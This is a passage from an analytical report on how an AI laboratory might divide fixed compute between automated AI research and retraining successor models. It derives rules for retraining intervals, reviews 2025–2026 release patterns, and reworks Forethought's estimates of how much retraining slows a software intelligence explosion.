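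**Stopping and restarting.** Time lost to stopping and restarting research also favours splitting the compute. Much of the work can stop safely because an automated researcher's notes and code are files. Most experiments can stop too. As Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues point out in *The longest training run* (2022), a developer can save a run's weights and the state of its optimizer (the program that adjusts them), then resume on other hardware. Setting everything up again may take longer, as it did at OpenAI after the security restrictions of July 2026. If restarting used up 10 of the 50 research days, the threshold at λ = 0.5 would rise from 2 to 3.1. Human researchers could recover part of the loss by planning experiments during the pause.

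**Speeding up research with more chips.** Jaffe and Sherburn note that a longer period allows more rounds of learning from results, while a bigger cluster only allows more experiments in each round. A single λ can describe this roughly, but extra chips may also stop helping altogether beyond some point. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* adds such a limit to the usual model of the feedback loop. If half the cluster can already run all the parallel experiments that research can use, pausing halves the research time and the extra chips don't speed up the work afterwards. For pausing to be the better choice, the successor would have to make each day of research more than twice as productive through better judgement alone. Any such limit therefore favours splitting the cluster, although a λ higher than assumed would favour pausing.

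Pausing all research would leave the training run unmonitored, and large runs break down. Sevilla and colleagues cite the logbook of Meta's OPT model, whose engineers could train on 128 servers for no more than a day or two at a time before a failure that people had to find and repair. OpenAI lists catching bugs and unsafe behaviour during training among the steps of its research, and its researchers' use of agents to monitor runs grew noticeably between January and August 2026. Monitoring needs few chips, so it is a reason to keep a small research staff running, but not to split the compute evenly.

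A more serious problem for the pause is that research done during pretraining can improve the same model's post-training. Splitting the compute then produces a better successor than pausing does. The size of this advantage depends on how many of the discoveries concern post-training.

**Knowing how good the successor will be.** A laboratory has to choose a plan before it has the successor, and even testing a finished model leaves m uncertain. The best model in *TasteVal* was 2.3 times as efficient as the human expert, with a 95% range from 1.15 to 4.37. Uncertainty favours the split when λ is below 1, because research then rises less than in proportion to m. Suppose s and λ are both 0.5, and m is equally likely to be 1 or 3. The pause and the even split would tie if m were certain to be 2, the average, but with this uncertainty the pause is about 3% worse on average.

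The loss is small because a laboratory with a disappointing successor can go back to the old model. If λ is 1, the old model then does as much research on the whole cluster after the pause as it would have done under the split. If the successor is no better than the old model, the laboratory also finds out after 50 days instead of 100, and can start on another 50 days earlier.

### Researching first and training later

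Both plans train the successor with the algorithms available on the first day. The laboratory could instead use every chip for research for 50 days, then train the successor for 50 days using what it has found. The successor would arrive on day 100, as it does under the split. If λ is 1, researching first is strictly better than splitting, because the old model does the same amount of research and finishes all of it in time to improve the successor. If λ is 0.5, the laboratory makes 29% less research progress than under the split, but the successor benefits from all of it.

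The choice between researching first and pausing is harder, because pausing provides a better researcher 50 days earlier, while researching first provides a better successor. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, 50 days of research raise the successor's effective compute by only 16%, which hardly seems worth the wait. If efficiency doubles every month, the same 50 days raise effective compute about threefold.

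Sevilla and colleagues worked out how long a developer should wait before starting a training run if it wants the best possible model by a fixed date and can't change the training method once the run has begun. Starting a day later shortens a run of L days by a fraction 1/L, but lets it use slightly better algorithms, which raise efficiency by a fraction g, the daily growth rate. Waiting therefore improves the model as long as g is greater than 1/L, and the best run lasts exactly 1/g days.

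Their growth rate also includes better hardware. In a later update, Epoch AI assumes that algorithms improve threefold a year and hardware price-performance improves 1.35-fold, and concludes that runs longer than 8.6 months don't make sense. Without the hardware gains, the limit rises to about 11 months. The table applies the same rule to other growth rates, with hardware fixed. The yearly rates come from estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collected, and the monthly doubling is Forethought's assumption for fully automated research.

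| Growth in algorithmic efficiency | Longest run worth starting now |
|---|---|
| 2.5-fold a year (pretraining at frontier scale) | 13 months |
| 3-fold a year (pretraining) | 11 months |
| 3.5-fold a year (all training methods) | 9.6 months |
| 10-fold a year (all training methods) | 5.2 months |
| Doubling every month | 1.4 months |

Training runs can now take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues. At the yearly rates in the table, a laboratory with a three-month run should start it at once. Waiting would be better only if efficiency doubled about every two months or faster. The rule is somewhat too favourable to waiting, because it is based only on getting the best model by a certain date. By waiting, a laboratory that wants to use the successor as a researcher also loses the work the successor could have done in the meantime.

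*Empirical Evidence Against "The Longest Training Run"* objects that developers don't seem to time their runs this way. The lengths of past runs fit all but the shortest of the model's limits, but many runs used outdated hardware and didn't seem designed to get the most computation per dollar. This is a good objection to using the model to predict what companies will do, but a weaker one to the rule itself, especially on fixed hardware, where the only reason to wait is better algorithms. The assumption that the method can't change during a run matters more, because a laboratory gains little by delaying pretraining if it can add most of its later discoveries in post-training.

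The case for a short run on many chips is stronger when a developer doesn't have to pay for the chips before the run begins. Sevilla and colleagues say that a developer who rents hardware, and needs only a small part of what is available, should wait as long as possible and then train very briefly on many more chips. A laboratory that can move chips freely between research and training is in a similar position, since it can use them for research until the run begins. It can't use more chips than it has, though, and a short run still has to use a large part of the cluster efficiently.

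Waiting can also be worthwhile when average progress is slow but one large improvement is close. Suppose the laboratory is about to start a 50-day training run when its researchers report that a new architecture could halve the compute needed, but that they need two weeks to confirm it. If they are right, waiting and then training takes 14 + 25 = 39 days, 11 fewer than starting at once. If the chance of success is only one half, the expected total is 51.5 days, 1.5 more than starting at once, although the laboratory would also get two more weeks of other research.

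## How often to retrain

A laboratory can replace the model behind its automated researchers every few weeks or every few years. Each retraining takes compute from research, but waiting longer keeps the researchers running on old algorithms, including ones they have already improved on. The best retraining interval depends mainly on how large a training run is and how fast algorithms improve.

### A rule for the interval

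The following rule is this report's own approximation, not a published result. A training run needs W units of computation, the cluster supplies C units a day, and D is the number of days between successive models. Because of new algorithms, the productivity that a freshly trained model would have grows by a fraction q each day.

Compare this laboratory with an ideal one, where training is free and the researchers always run on the latest algorithms. Training takes a share W/(CD) of the real laboratory's cluster. Its researchers' model is D/2 days old on average, so their productivity is about qD/2 below that of a fresh model. The total loss is:

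**W/(CD) + qD/2**

A longer interval makes training cheaper and the algorithms older. The total is smallest when the two losses are equal, which happens at:

**D = √(2W/(qC))**

The training share is then:

**s = √(qW/(2C))**

Businesses use a formula of the same form to decide how often to reorder stock when each order has a fixed cost and unsold goods cost money to store.

Suppose a training run would occupy the whole cluster for 5 days, which is realistic for a current model, judging by Kaplan's statement about the size of recent Claude runs. If productivity doubles every 300 days, q is 0.23% a day, so the best interval is about 66 days and the training share is 8%. If productivity doubles every 30 days, the best interval falls to about 21 days and the training share rises to 24%. So when progress is faster, it is best to retrain more often and spend a larger share of compute on training.

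| Run, in days of the whole cluster | Time for productivity to double | Best interval | Training share | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 300 days | 66 days | 8% | 15% |
| 5 | 4.5 months | 44 days | 11% | 22% |
| 5 | 30 days | 21 days | 24% | 48% |
| 50 | 300 days | 208 days | 24% | 48% |
| 0.5 | 30 days | 6.6 days | 8% | 15% |

Chan and colleagues use 4.5 months as the current doubling time for training efficiency. Treating it as the doubling time for productivity assumes that researchers become twice as productive when effective compute doubles. Chan and colleagues also make this assumption, which they call potentially questionable.

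The rule is valid only while both losses are small, and the total loss of 48% for the 5-day run with a 30-day doubling time is too large. A more exact calculation for this case, which compounds the daily gains and multiplies the losses instead of adding them, gives an interval of about 25 days and a training share of 20%. Retraining every 21 days, as the rule recommends, would still achieve more than 99% of the best result, because research speed changes little near the best interval. In the 300-day case, retraining twice or half as often as the rule recommends raises the total loss only from 15% to 19%.

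The returns to parallel research, λ, don't affect the best retraining interval if a better model is equivalent to more copies of the old one. In that case, λ shrinks the loss from using an outdated model and the loss from having fewer chips by the same proportion. If better judgement speeds up research directly, as in *TasteVal*, λ shrinks only the loss from having fewer chips. With λ at 0.6, the best interval is then 23% shorter than in the first case.

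The rule also leaves out the time between the start of a run and the successor's first day of work. A 5-day run on the whole cluster delivers a model whose algorithms are 5 days old. The laboratory loses another 1% of research to this delay at the slower rate of progress and 12% at the faster one, but the best interval doesn't change, because the delay is the same however often the laboratory retrains. If the laboratory instead spreads each run over the whole interval, the successor is D days out of date when it arrives and 2D days out of date when the next one replaces it. In the 300-day case, the best interval then falls from 66 days to 38, and the training share rises to 13%.

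### When run sizes and progress change

When better algorithms double training efficiency, a laboratory can also halve the length of a run instead of training a better model, as Forethought points out. By the more exact calculation, halving the 5-day run speeds up research by only 5% if productivity doubles every 300 days, and by 16% if it doubles every 30 days.

If productivity rises in proportion to effective compute, using a doubling of efficiency to train a better model doubles productivity, which is far more valuable than the 16% gain from a shorter run. But if ten times the effective compute only doubles productivity, the better model makes researchers 23% more productive, which isn't much more than 16%. Shrinking the runs is therefore attractive when progress is fast and extra training compute adds little to researchers' productivity.

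Laboratories have usually made each generation larger instead. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI said that releasing a model a hundred times larger every two years would require computing capacity to grow tenfold a year, which is unrealistic. A release every three years might be feasible, but capacity would still have to grow fivefold a year.

On fixed hardware, this kind of growth soon stops. A run 100 times as large as the 5-day run would occupy the whole cluster for 500 days. Under Sevilla and colleagues' rule, the longest worthwhile run is only about 430 days if algorithmic efficiency doubles every 300 days. A run ten times as large is possible, but it raises the best retraining interval to 208 days and the training share to 24%.

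A laboratory can also choose the size of the run and the interval between runs together. This example again assumes that a tenfold larger run doubles researchers' productivity, and it uses a numerical version of the calculation that includes the delay while a run lasts. If productivity doubles every 300 days, research is fastest with a 36-day run about every 200 days. If it doubles every 30 days, the best plan is a 3.6-day run about every 20 days. The training share is 18% in both cases. Faster progress therefore calls for a larger share only when the size of the run is fixed. A laboratory that can shrink its runs should instead retrain more often with smaller ones.

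The pace of progress also depends on how many chips the laboratory leaves for research. If training takes 24% of the cluster and λ is 0.6, research goes at about 85% of its full speed, so q falls. Allowing for this lengthens the 21-day interval to about 22 days and lowers training's share to 22%. With an 8% share, the correction is too small to matter. But if each successor is a better researcher and makes progress faster, q rises, and the laboratory should retrain sooner each time.

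A minimum duration for training runs is a more serious problem. Suppose productivity doubles every 30 days, but a run takes at least 60 days however many chips it has. The laboratory can still produce a successor every 21 days by running about three at once, each on a twelfth of the cluster. Training's share of compute remains 24%, but algorithms improve fourfold during each run, so every successor still starts work with a quarter of the productivity that the latest algorithms would give it.

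### Improving a model without replacing it

The laboratory can avoid some of the drawbacks of retraining by improving the model it already has. Eth and Davidson's figure for such gains is based on an early survey of this approach, *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023). Davidson, Denain and colleagues reviewed methods that give a finished model tools, better prompts, software that organises its work, ways to choose among several answers, or better data for fine-tuning. They estimated how much more training compute would have produced the same improvement on a benchmark.

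Most methods for improving an already trained model were worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and some were worth more than a twentyfold increase. For example, Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters, learned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It then beat GPT-3, which was trained with about 20 times as much compute, on tests of factual knowledge and mathematics. The extra training took about 0.1% of the original compute, and most methods that needed fine-tuning took less than 1%.

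Davidson and colleagues took these figures from other researchers' published results and had little confidence in any single estimate. The gains were often limited to particular skills. Training InstructGPT to follow instructions improved that skill as much as using more than 3,900 times the training compute would have, but it brought no gain on many language benchmarks. It was unclear how well the methods combine.

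Some of them also greatly increased the compute needed to run the model. Prompting a model to reason step by step needed no training, but each answer took about ten times as much compute. Generating 100 solutions to a mathematics problem and choosing the best improved performance more than a 26-fold increase in training compute would, but used about 200 times as much inference compute. On fixed hardware, a laboratory that applied this method to all its automated researchers' work could run only one for every 200 it ran before. Each would have to be 200 times as productive to keep total output the same, before counting the chips needed for experiments.

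Since 2023, post-training has become much more powerful and now uses much more compute. Until recently, developers typically used a hundred times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Around September 2024, researchers developed new methods for training models to reason, and tripling post-training compute became at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute. Epoch AI estimates, from limited data, that a model trained with these methods can match one trained without them while using about a tenth of the pretraining compute. OpenAI probably used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, but GPT-5 was better at many useful tasks.

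Epoch AI also found that the best score on its index of AI capabilities rose almost twice as fast from April 2024 as in the two years before. The change roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models, though the timing alone can't show how much of the acceleration came from post-training. According to one estimate that Epoch AI cites, developers are increasing the compute for reasoning training tenfold every four months, a pace Epoch AI expected to last little more than a year. The 1% figure from 2023 is therefore badly out of date for the largest gains, as Grok 4 suggests, since its training compute was reportedly split evenly between pretraining and reinforcement learning.

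Suppose productivity doubles every 300 days, a full run takes 5 days of the cluster's compute, and half of all progress can reach the researchers through post-training alone. If post-training takes 1% of the full run's compute, then under a version of the retraining rule, the laboratory should repeat it about every 9 days and train a new base about every 93 days. This reduces the total loss from 15% to 12%. If 90% of progress can reach the researchers through post-training, the laboratory should train a new base about every 207 days, and the loss falls to 6%.

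If post-training instead takes half the compute and delivers half the progress, the best interval is 66 days for both, and separating them has no benefit. Keeping the old base helps only to the extent that post-training's share of the progress exceeds its share of the compute. Nobody has published that comparison for a leading laboratory. Chan and colleagues list repeated post-training among the possible ways around long training runs, but say it's unclear how far it can go.

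More efficient inference and better tools require even less training. They usually help the successor as well as the present model, so they are no reason to retrain sooner. Falling prices are a poor measure of these gains. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that the price of reaching a given level of performance fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level, but some of that fall came from better hardware and some from newly trained, smaller models that do the same work.

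Written notes are a clearer example of a gain without retraining. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman said that two years earlier people at OpenAI would have expected AI agents to need very long contexts, meaning much more text in view at once, but that letting agents write things down and look them up later has worked surprisingly well. An automated researcher can use such notes to avoid repeating a failed experiment.

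A model that could learn continually from its work might not need a retraining interval. But continual learning is one of the big unsolved problems, according to the introduction to *OpenAI's Yann Dubois*, an interview with a leader of the company's post-training research. An agent can also improve without retraining by redesigning its scaffold, the software that organises its work. This takes seconds, whereas better pretraining takes months. But Ord expects these gains to run out quickly if the model itself doesn't change, because scaffolds are only a small part of what makes a good researcher.

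### AI 2027's sequence of runs

In AI 2027, the leading company switches from training new base models to further training an old one. The scenario's compute forecast gives the following runs. The last column is calculated from the end dates.

| Model | Training period | Operations | Time since the previous model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-0 | October 2024 to May 2025 | 10^27 | |
| Agent-1 | July 2025 to February 2026 | 4 × 10^27 | 9 months |
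| Agent-2 | April 2026 to March 2027 | 2 × 10^28 | 13 months |
| Agent-3 | March to August 2027 | 10^28 more | 5 months |
| Agent-4 | August to December 2027 | 10^28 more | 4 months |

The company trains Agent-3 and Agent-4 by adding about 10^28 operations each time to the existing model, and it starts no large pretraining run in 2027. Training a new model from scratch with the same total as Agent-3 would take 3 × 10^28 operations, three times what the company adds, and matching Agent-4's total would take four times what it adds. By the retraining rule, cutting a run to a third of its size shortens the best interval between runs by a factor of 1.7, if the smaller run delivers the same progress.

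It probably wouldn't deliver all of it, because the company can't easily add a new architecture or better pretraining data to a model it pretrained in 2026. The forecast partly avoids this limit by assuming a lot of distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one. The forecast's most intelligent model shrinks from about 10 trillion parameters to 2 trillion by the end of 2027. A model a fifth the size can't be the old weights with more training, so the company must be training new, smaller models as well, though the table of runs doesn't list them separately.

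The gaps of four and five months also look far too long for the scenario's pace. In the third quarter of 2027, research goes 50 times as fast as it would without AI. If training efficiency now doubles every 4.5 months, it would then double in less than three days, and a researcher with a five-month-old model would be far out of date. The sequence makes sense only because the company continuously post-trains its largest model and deploys new checkpoints, or saved versions. Agent-3 and Agent-4 are therefore stages of one long process, and the retraining interval that matters is the time between checkpoints, which the forecast doesn't include.

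### How often laboratories release new models

In March 2025, Forethought put the gap between frontier models at one to two years, although a training run took only about three months. Releases have since become much more frequent. *AI Releases Are Accelerating...Even More?* notes that Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, Opus 4.7 in April and Opus 4.8 in May. OpenAI's releases averaged 38 days apart, from GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February through GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 on 23 April.

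New base models are harder to count because companies often don't announce them. GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 all have a knowledge cutoff of 31 August 2025, which suggests that they share a base. *GPT 6*, a compilation of news about OpenAI's models, quotes Brockman describing GPT-5.5 as "a new base" and "a new pre-train". GPT-6 Astra followed on 3 September. OpenAI said it built the model on advances that included pretraining (Fox Business, *OpenAI unveils GPT-6 Astra with major advances in AI capabilities*), but Brockman didn't answer when Stratechery asked whether it was a new pretrained model.

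If GPT-5.2 (December 2025) and Astra both had new base models, OpenAI was introducing a new base every four to five months. If Astra reused GPT-5.5's base, the gap is longer. Version numbers don't show which is true. *GPT 6* reports that shortly before the release, OpenAI had not decided whether to call Astra GPT-6 or GPT-5.7.

At the present doubling time of 4.5 months, the retraining rule gives an interval of 44 days between runs that each occupy the whole cluster for 5 days. The frequent releases of 2026 were spaced at close to that interval, but this is weak evidence for the rule. Many of them probably reused a base and so needed less compute than a full run, for which the rule gives an even shorter interval. OpenAI's new bases seem to have come about three times as far apart as the rule gives for 5-day runs. For 50-day runs, the rule gives an interval of about 140 days, but such runs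 would use more than a third of the compute for research and training, well above the estimated share for OpenAI's final runs in 2024.

Release dates also don't show exactly when researchers get a new model. Anthropic decided on 24 February 2026 to use Claude Mythos Preview internally, six weeks before it announced the model on 7 April. Laboratories may use intermediate checkpoints that they never release. Ord suggests requiring companies to report the generation times of their pretraining and post-training, which would show the actual interval.

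Research productivity is only one influence on when a company trains a new model, and until recently it was probably a minor one. Competition pushes companies to release sooner. OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 one week after Anthropic's latest model, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model* (2026). Competition can also delay a new base model. In 2025, Anthropic's models were consistently better at coding than OpenAI's, and customers had been expecting a model called GPT-5 since 2023. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI responded by scaling up post-training on a smaller model as far as it could, because a larger pretraining run, or the same post-training on a model the size of GPT-4.5, would have taken too much time or too much experiment compute.

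At AI companies, customer demand makes compute contention worse. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told the publication Transformer about a three-way trade-off between pretraining, post-training and inference. Companies lacked the compute to scale up pretraining while also running the inference and experiments that make new models better. Even without those other uses, they didn't have enough chips in one place for a very large training run.

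New hardware therefore affects the timing too. Brockman told Stratechery that Astra was OpenAI's first run on more than 100,000 GPUs, and agreed that early trouble with Nvidia's new hardware had made it harder to release very large models on time. Larger projects to add capacity also take longer, and Epoch AI's best guess is that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to the lead time. The training time of leading language models has also grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, according to another Epoch AI analysis, which covers 38 models. Adding chips during a run can offset some of this increase. A laboratory with fixed hardware would have no new chips to wait for, which would remove one of the main reasons to delay a large run.

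Once a company has paid for an expensive base model, it can spread the cost over several releases. In an interview with Kantrowitz (2026), *OpenAI President Greg Brockman on GPT-5.5 “Spud,” AI Model Moats*, Brockman called GPT-5.5 "a beginning point" for a series of models. Reusing a base model also lets the company keep much of the software that serves it. New post-training data and tasks become available whether or not there is a new base model.

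Safety tests and government reviews can delay a model's release without delaying its internal use. *GPT 6* reproduces a report that Astra and its related models would be the first to go through a planned federal process for submitting models before release. OpenAI was already testing the models internally at the time. If such a review covers only public releases, a laboratory can run its automated researchers on a new model before customers get it, so it may upgrade those researchers more often than it releases models.

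## How much retraining slows the feedback loop

Retraining slows the software feedback loop by taking chips from research and by delaying when discoveries can help the automated researchers. Whether it would help more to give research more chips or to shorten training runs depends on how much of the slowdown comes from each cause.

### The cost of the chips alone

Even if every discovery reached the researchers immediately, spending a constant share s of compute on training would make progress take 1/(1 − s)^λ times as long. If λ is 1 and s is one half, it takes twice as long. In Eth and Davidson's example of an accelerating loop, an unlimited number of doublings would in theory fit into eight months. Spending half the compute on training would extend that to sixteen months if λ is 1, or about twelve if λ is 0.6.

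Because this slows every doubling equally, the condition for acceleration is still an r above 1.

Cunningham and colleagues generalize this condition. Better algorithms affect the search for further improvements by several routes, such as making the AI researchers more capable or using up the easy discoveries. For each route, they consider the percentage change in the output of new improvements when efficiency rises by 1%. If these percentages add up to more than 1%, the loop accelerates without any growth in chips or staff. Halving research compute lowers the output of improvements, but it doesn't change the percentages as long as they don't depend on the amount of compute.

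By their rough estimate, the loop is still below the threshold. To reach it, a one-point gain on Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Since the launch of coding agents, a one-point gain has raised productivity by about 9%, though that figure has been rising.

### A training share that keeps rising

Training can stop the acceleration only if its share of the chips keeps rising. Suppose r is 1.2, and each doubling of efficiency forces the laboratory to move 11% of its remaining research chips to training. The lost chips then cancel the benefit of better researchers, and progress continues at a steady pace. A training share that started at 10% would reach about 50% after five doublings. If r is 1.9, research would have to lose 28% of its chips at every doubling to keep the pace steady. In general, the pace stays steady when research's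 share of the chips shrinks by a factor of 2^(1 − 1/r) per doubling, whatever λ is.

This could happen if training runs stayed the same size while progress sped up. Under the retraining rule, a lab whose progress becomes four times as fast should retrain twice as often, which doubles the training share. The share can't rise for long, because it can't exceed 100%. If it levels off below that, acceleration resumes. A lab can avoid the rise by making its runs smaller as algorithms improve, and the main published analysis of retraining assumes labs will do this.

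### One more doubling

That analysis is a rough research note that Tom Davidson wrote for Forethought in March 2025. It measures acceleration by N, the number of times software efficiency has to double before software progress goes twice as fast, so a low N means rapid acceleration. Davidson's median estimate for fully automated research is about 5, but N could be as low as 2 or higher than 10.

Retraining adds a second step to the loop. The laboratory first improves its algorithms, then trains a model with them. For the cycle to go twice as fast, both steps have to take half as long. Five doublings of efficiency halve the research time. A sixth halves the training time, because the laboratory can train an equally good model with half the computation. The pace therefore doubles after six doublings instead of five, and Davidson concludes that acceleration takes only about 20% longer.

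The extra doubling matters more when acceleration is fast. If N is 1, retraining raises it to 2. But N stays finite, so a loop that would accelerate without retraining still accelerates with it.

N follows from r. Take λ as 1, and let A be software efficiency. Research labour grows in proportion to A, while further improvements become harder to find in proportion to A^(1/r). The pace of progress is therefore proportional to A^(1 − 1/r). After N doublings it has grown by a factor of 2^(N(1 − 1/r)), which equals 2 when:

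**N = r/(r − 1)**

Davidson's N of 5 corresponds to an r of 1.25. For other values of λ, the right-hand side is divided by λ.

### The estimates of r

Ho and Whitfill estimated r for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. They measured research effort by the number of papers published in each field and compared its growth with estimates of how fast algorithms had improved. Their central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9, with the highest for language models. N falls from 6 to about 2.1 across that range, so by Davidson's reasoning the extra doubling adds between 17% and 47%.

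The ranges for r are wide. The 90% interval for language models runs from 1.07 to 3.21, but the intervals for the other two fields extend below 1, to 0.73 and 0.38. If r is below 1, progress slows down with or without retraining, and N has no meaning.

Ho and Whitfill acknowledge that their data are weak. Counting papers on language models misses ideas from other fields, such as the residual connections that the transformer took from computer vision. They also had only an average growth rate for software quality, not yearly measurements, so they assumed steady progress, though reasoning models may have changed the rate.

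They outline a second method, which uses OpenAI's inputs from 2022 to 2025. Compute spending grew about 3.7-fold a year, staff about 2.3-fold and algorithmic efficiency about threefold. With a weight of two thirds on compute and one third on staff, these figures give an r of about 0.96, just below the threshold. This method leaves out academic research. Because academic inputs probably grew more slowly than OpenAI's, including them would raise r.

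A shortage of experiments is a harder objection, because it could prevent a software intelligence explosion even if retraining took no time. These values of r apply when labour and experiment compute grow together, but on fixed hardware only labour grows. If the two inputs combine in a Cobb-Douglas function with two thirds of the weight on compute, the effective r is a third of the estimate, so the range of 1.2 to 1.9 falls to 0.4 to 0.63.

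### Why shorter runs cost more than one doubling

Davidson's step from 5 to 6 leaves out the discoveries used up by efficiency gains that only shorten training runs. Doubling efficiency this way doesn't improve the automated researchers, but it still makes the next discoveries harder to find.

Retraining slows the feedback loop substantially. With r at 1.25 and λ at 1, each doubling makes further progress about 1.74 times as hard. Normally it also doubles the research labour, so the pace of research rises by 15%, and five such gains double the pace. The sixth doubling goes into shorter training runs and adds no labour, so the pace falls from 2 times its original level to 1.15 times. The laboratory then needs four more ordinary doublings to return to twice the original pace, making ten in all.

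The same calculation for other values of r, which is not part of any published source, gives twice the original N every time:

| r | N without retraining | N with one extra doubling | N when the extra doubling also makes research harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 6 | 7 | 12 |
| 1.25 | 5 | 6 | 10 |
| 1.5 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| 1.9 | 2.1 | 3.1 | 4.2 |

More generally, retraining multiplies N by 1 + λ, so N rises by 60% if λ is 0.6. For a given starting pace, the time an explosion takes is proportional to N, so retraining would make it take 60% to 100% longer, rather than about 20%.

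Two things could reduce this. An equally good model trained with half the computation may be smaller and need less compute to run, in which case the laboratory does get more researchers from the doubling. Extra training compute may also do little for researchers' productivity. If ten times as much only doubles productivity, giving some of it up lowers productivity only slightly, and N rises by about 30% when λ is 1. Davidson's qualitative conclusion holds in every version: a loop with r above 1 still accelerates if runs can keep getting shorter.

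### The spreadsheet models

The note also contains two simple spreadsheet models, which give much bigger slowdowns than the theory. In both, a lab has just trained an AI that can do all AI research, using 10^29 operations over 100 days. Software then improves about ten times as fast as it did in early 2025.

In the model without retraining, every discovery immediately makes the researchers more productive. In the model with retraining, half the compute goes to finding better algorithms and half to further training of the existing AI. Each new training operation adds to the effective compute of the original run, and adds more as the algorithms improve. The AI's productivity rises in proportion to its accumulated effective training compute.

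The results are the number of months until efficiency becomes infinite in the model. In reality, progress would reach some other limit first.

| N | First doubling of efficiency, with constant labour | Explosion without retraining | With retraining, after a 100-day first run | With retraining, after a 30-day first run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 1.4 months | 8 months | 27 months | 16 months |
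| 3 | 1.2 months | 5 months | 16 months | 10 months |
| 2 | 1.1 months | 3 months | 10 months | Not given |
| 1.5 | 0.5 months | 1.3 months | 4.6 months | 3.2 months |

Retraining makes the explosion take about three times as long if the first training run lasted 100 days, and two to two and a half times as long if it lasted 30 days. Davidson concludes that an explosion in less than 10 months is unlikely while runs take about three months, unless improvements that don't require full retraining are large. If runs have shortened to a month or less by the time AI does all the research, an explosion that fast becomes much more plausible.

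Davidson attributes the gap between the theory and the spreadsheets to their different starting points. In the theory, training runs get shorter as progress speeds up, so they're already short by the time progress is ten times as fast. The spreadsheets start with fast progress and a long run. The spreadsheets better fit a sudden, unexpected automation of research, while the theory better fits a gradual one.

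That is only part of the explanation. In the long run, the spreadsheet model with retraining also has twice the N of the model without it. At an r of 1.5, its pace doubles every six doublings of efficiency, compared with every four in the theory. The spreadsheets account for the loss from using a discovery to shorten training, which the theory leaves out. When the theory includes that loss, it gives a twofold slowdown at λ = 1, about the same as the spreadsheet with a 30-day first run.

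Training runs have been getting longer so far. But a laboratory could finish many recent ones much sooner by using more of its fleet, so the gradual scenario still seems possible.

### Separating the lost chips from the wait

The numbers don't support attributing the threefold slowdown to the half of the compute that goes to training, but seeing why requires resolving two inconsistencies in the note.

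The following reconstruction reproduces the spreadsheet's main results for N = 3. Let p be cumulative research and u the accumulated effective training compute, both equal to 1 at the start. Each day:

- cumulative research grows by u/60, because half the chips would take 60 days to double it at the initial level of productivity;
- effective training compute grows by p^1.5/200, because half the chips would need 200 days to repeat the original 100-day run.

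In this reconstruction, effective training compute is 1.6 times its original value on day 60, 2.6 times on day 100 and 13 times on day 200. The note's table lists 1.6, 2.5 and 13, but its text gives a 100-fold gain after 200 days. The table is almost certainly right, since the reconstruction reaches a 100-fold gain only around day 285.

On day 200, the algorithms are about 52 times as efficient as at the start, but the researchers are only 13 times as productive. They lag well behind what their own discoveries would make possible because most of their training used older algorithms.

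The other inconsistency is in the starting speed. Davidson writes that all the compute goes to research in the model without retraining, which should make research go twice as fast, but also that efficiency would initially double in 35 days in both models. The 35 days match research on half the chips, where cumulative research doubles in 60 days and efficiency, which grows faster, doubles in 35. The five months without retraining also fit half speed better, because the reconstruction gives about four months at half speed and two at full speed.

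Both columns of the comparison seem to be based on half the chips doing research. If so, the threefold slowdown doesn't include the effect of having less compute for research. It comes entirely from the time training takes to turn discoveries into better AI researchers.

The reconstruction can separate the two effects by adding an imaginary laboratory with two complete clusters, one for training and one for research:

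| Laboratory | 100-day first run | 30-day first run |
|---|---|---|
| All chips do research, and discoveries help at once | 2.0 months | 2.0 months |
| Half the chips do research, and discoveries help at once | 3.9 months | 3.9 months |
| Discoveries need training, with a full cluster for each activity | 7.5 months | 4.4 months |
| Discoveries need training, and the two activities share one cluster | 15 months | 8.7 months |

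Sharing a cluster between training and research doubles the time in every case, because each activity runs at half speed. Having to train multiplies the time again, by almost four with a 100-day run and by about two with a 30-day run. With the 100-day run, the combined slowdown is more than sevenfold compared with a laboratory that only does research and benefits from it immediately.

The two effects are partly linked. In the third row, training on the full cluster also delivers improvements sooner than training on half of it would, so sharing compute lengthens the wait as well as reducing the research. If λ is below 1, half the chips do more than half the research, so sharing reduces the research by somewhat less than a factor of two.

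An even split is close to the best choice in this model. The explosion takes about 15 months for any training share from 30% to 50%, 17 months for a share of 70%, and 21 months for a share of 10%. A laboratory that kept training at a tenth of its compute, roughly the estimated share of OpenAI's final runs in 2024, would discover algorithms quickly but take a long time to train models that use them.

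### Starting again from nothing

The spreadsheet's assumption of continuous retraining is optimistic, because when an improvement such as a new architecture requires a new model, the first 100 days of training don't carry over. Ege Erdil, an AI forecaster, made a version of the spreadsheet model in which every new AI model is trained from scratch, but Forethought's note doesn't include its results.

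Suppose the laboratory wants the best new model it can train from scratch in a single run by day 200, under the same assumptions as before. Its best plan is to use every chip for research until day 108, then every chip for training. The new model would be about 9 times as productive as the first, compared with 13 times for continuous retraining on half the chips.

The modest gap understates the advantage of continuous retraining, which improves the researchers along the way, while a laboratory that starts from scratch has the old ones for all 200 days. Starting from scratch also depends on moving every chip from research to training at once. If the laboratory could never use more than half the cluster for either research or training, a single run from scratch would give a model only 2.2 times as productive by day 200. Most of the difference between 2.2 and 9 comes from how freely chips can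 move, so this flexibility is much more valuable to a laboratory that has to replace its base models.

### The limit that delay sets

In both spreadsheets, progress can become infinite because training can keep speeding up without limit. Burtsev examines what happens if the delay between an improvement and its effect on research has a fixed length, τ (tau). This delay covers every step in between, including training, testing and deploying the successor.

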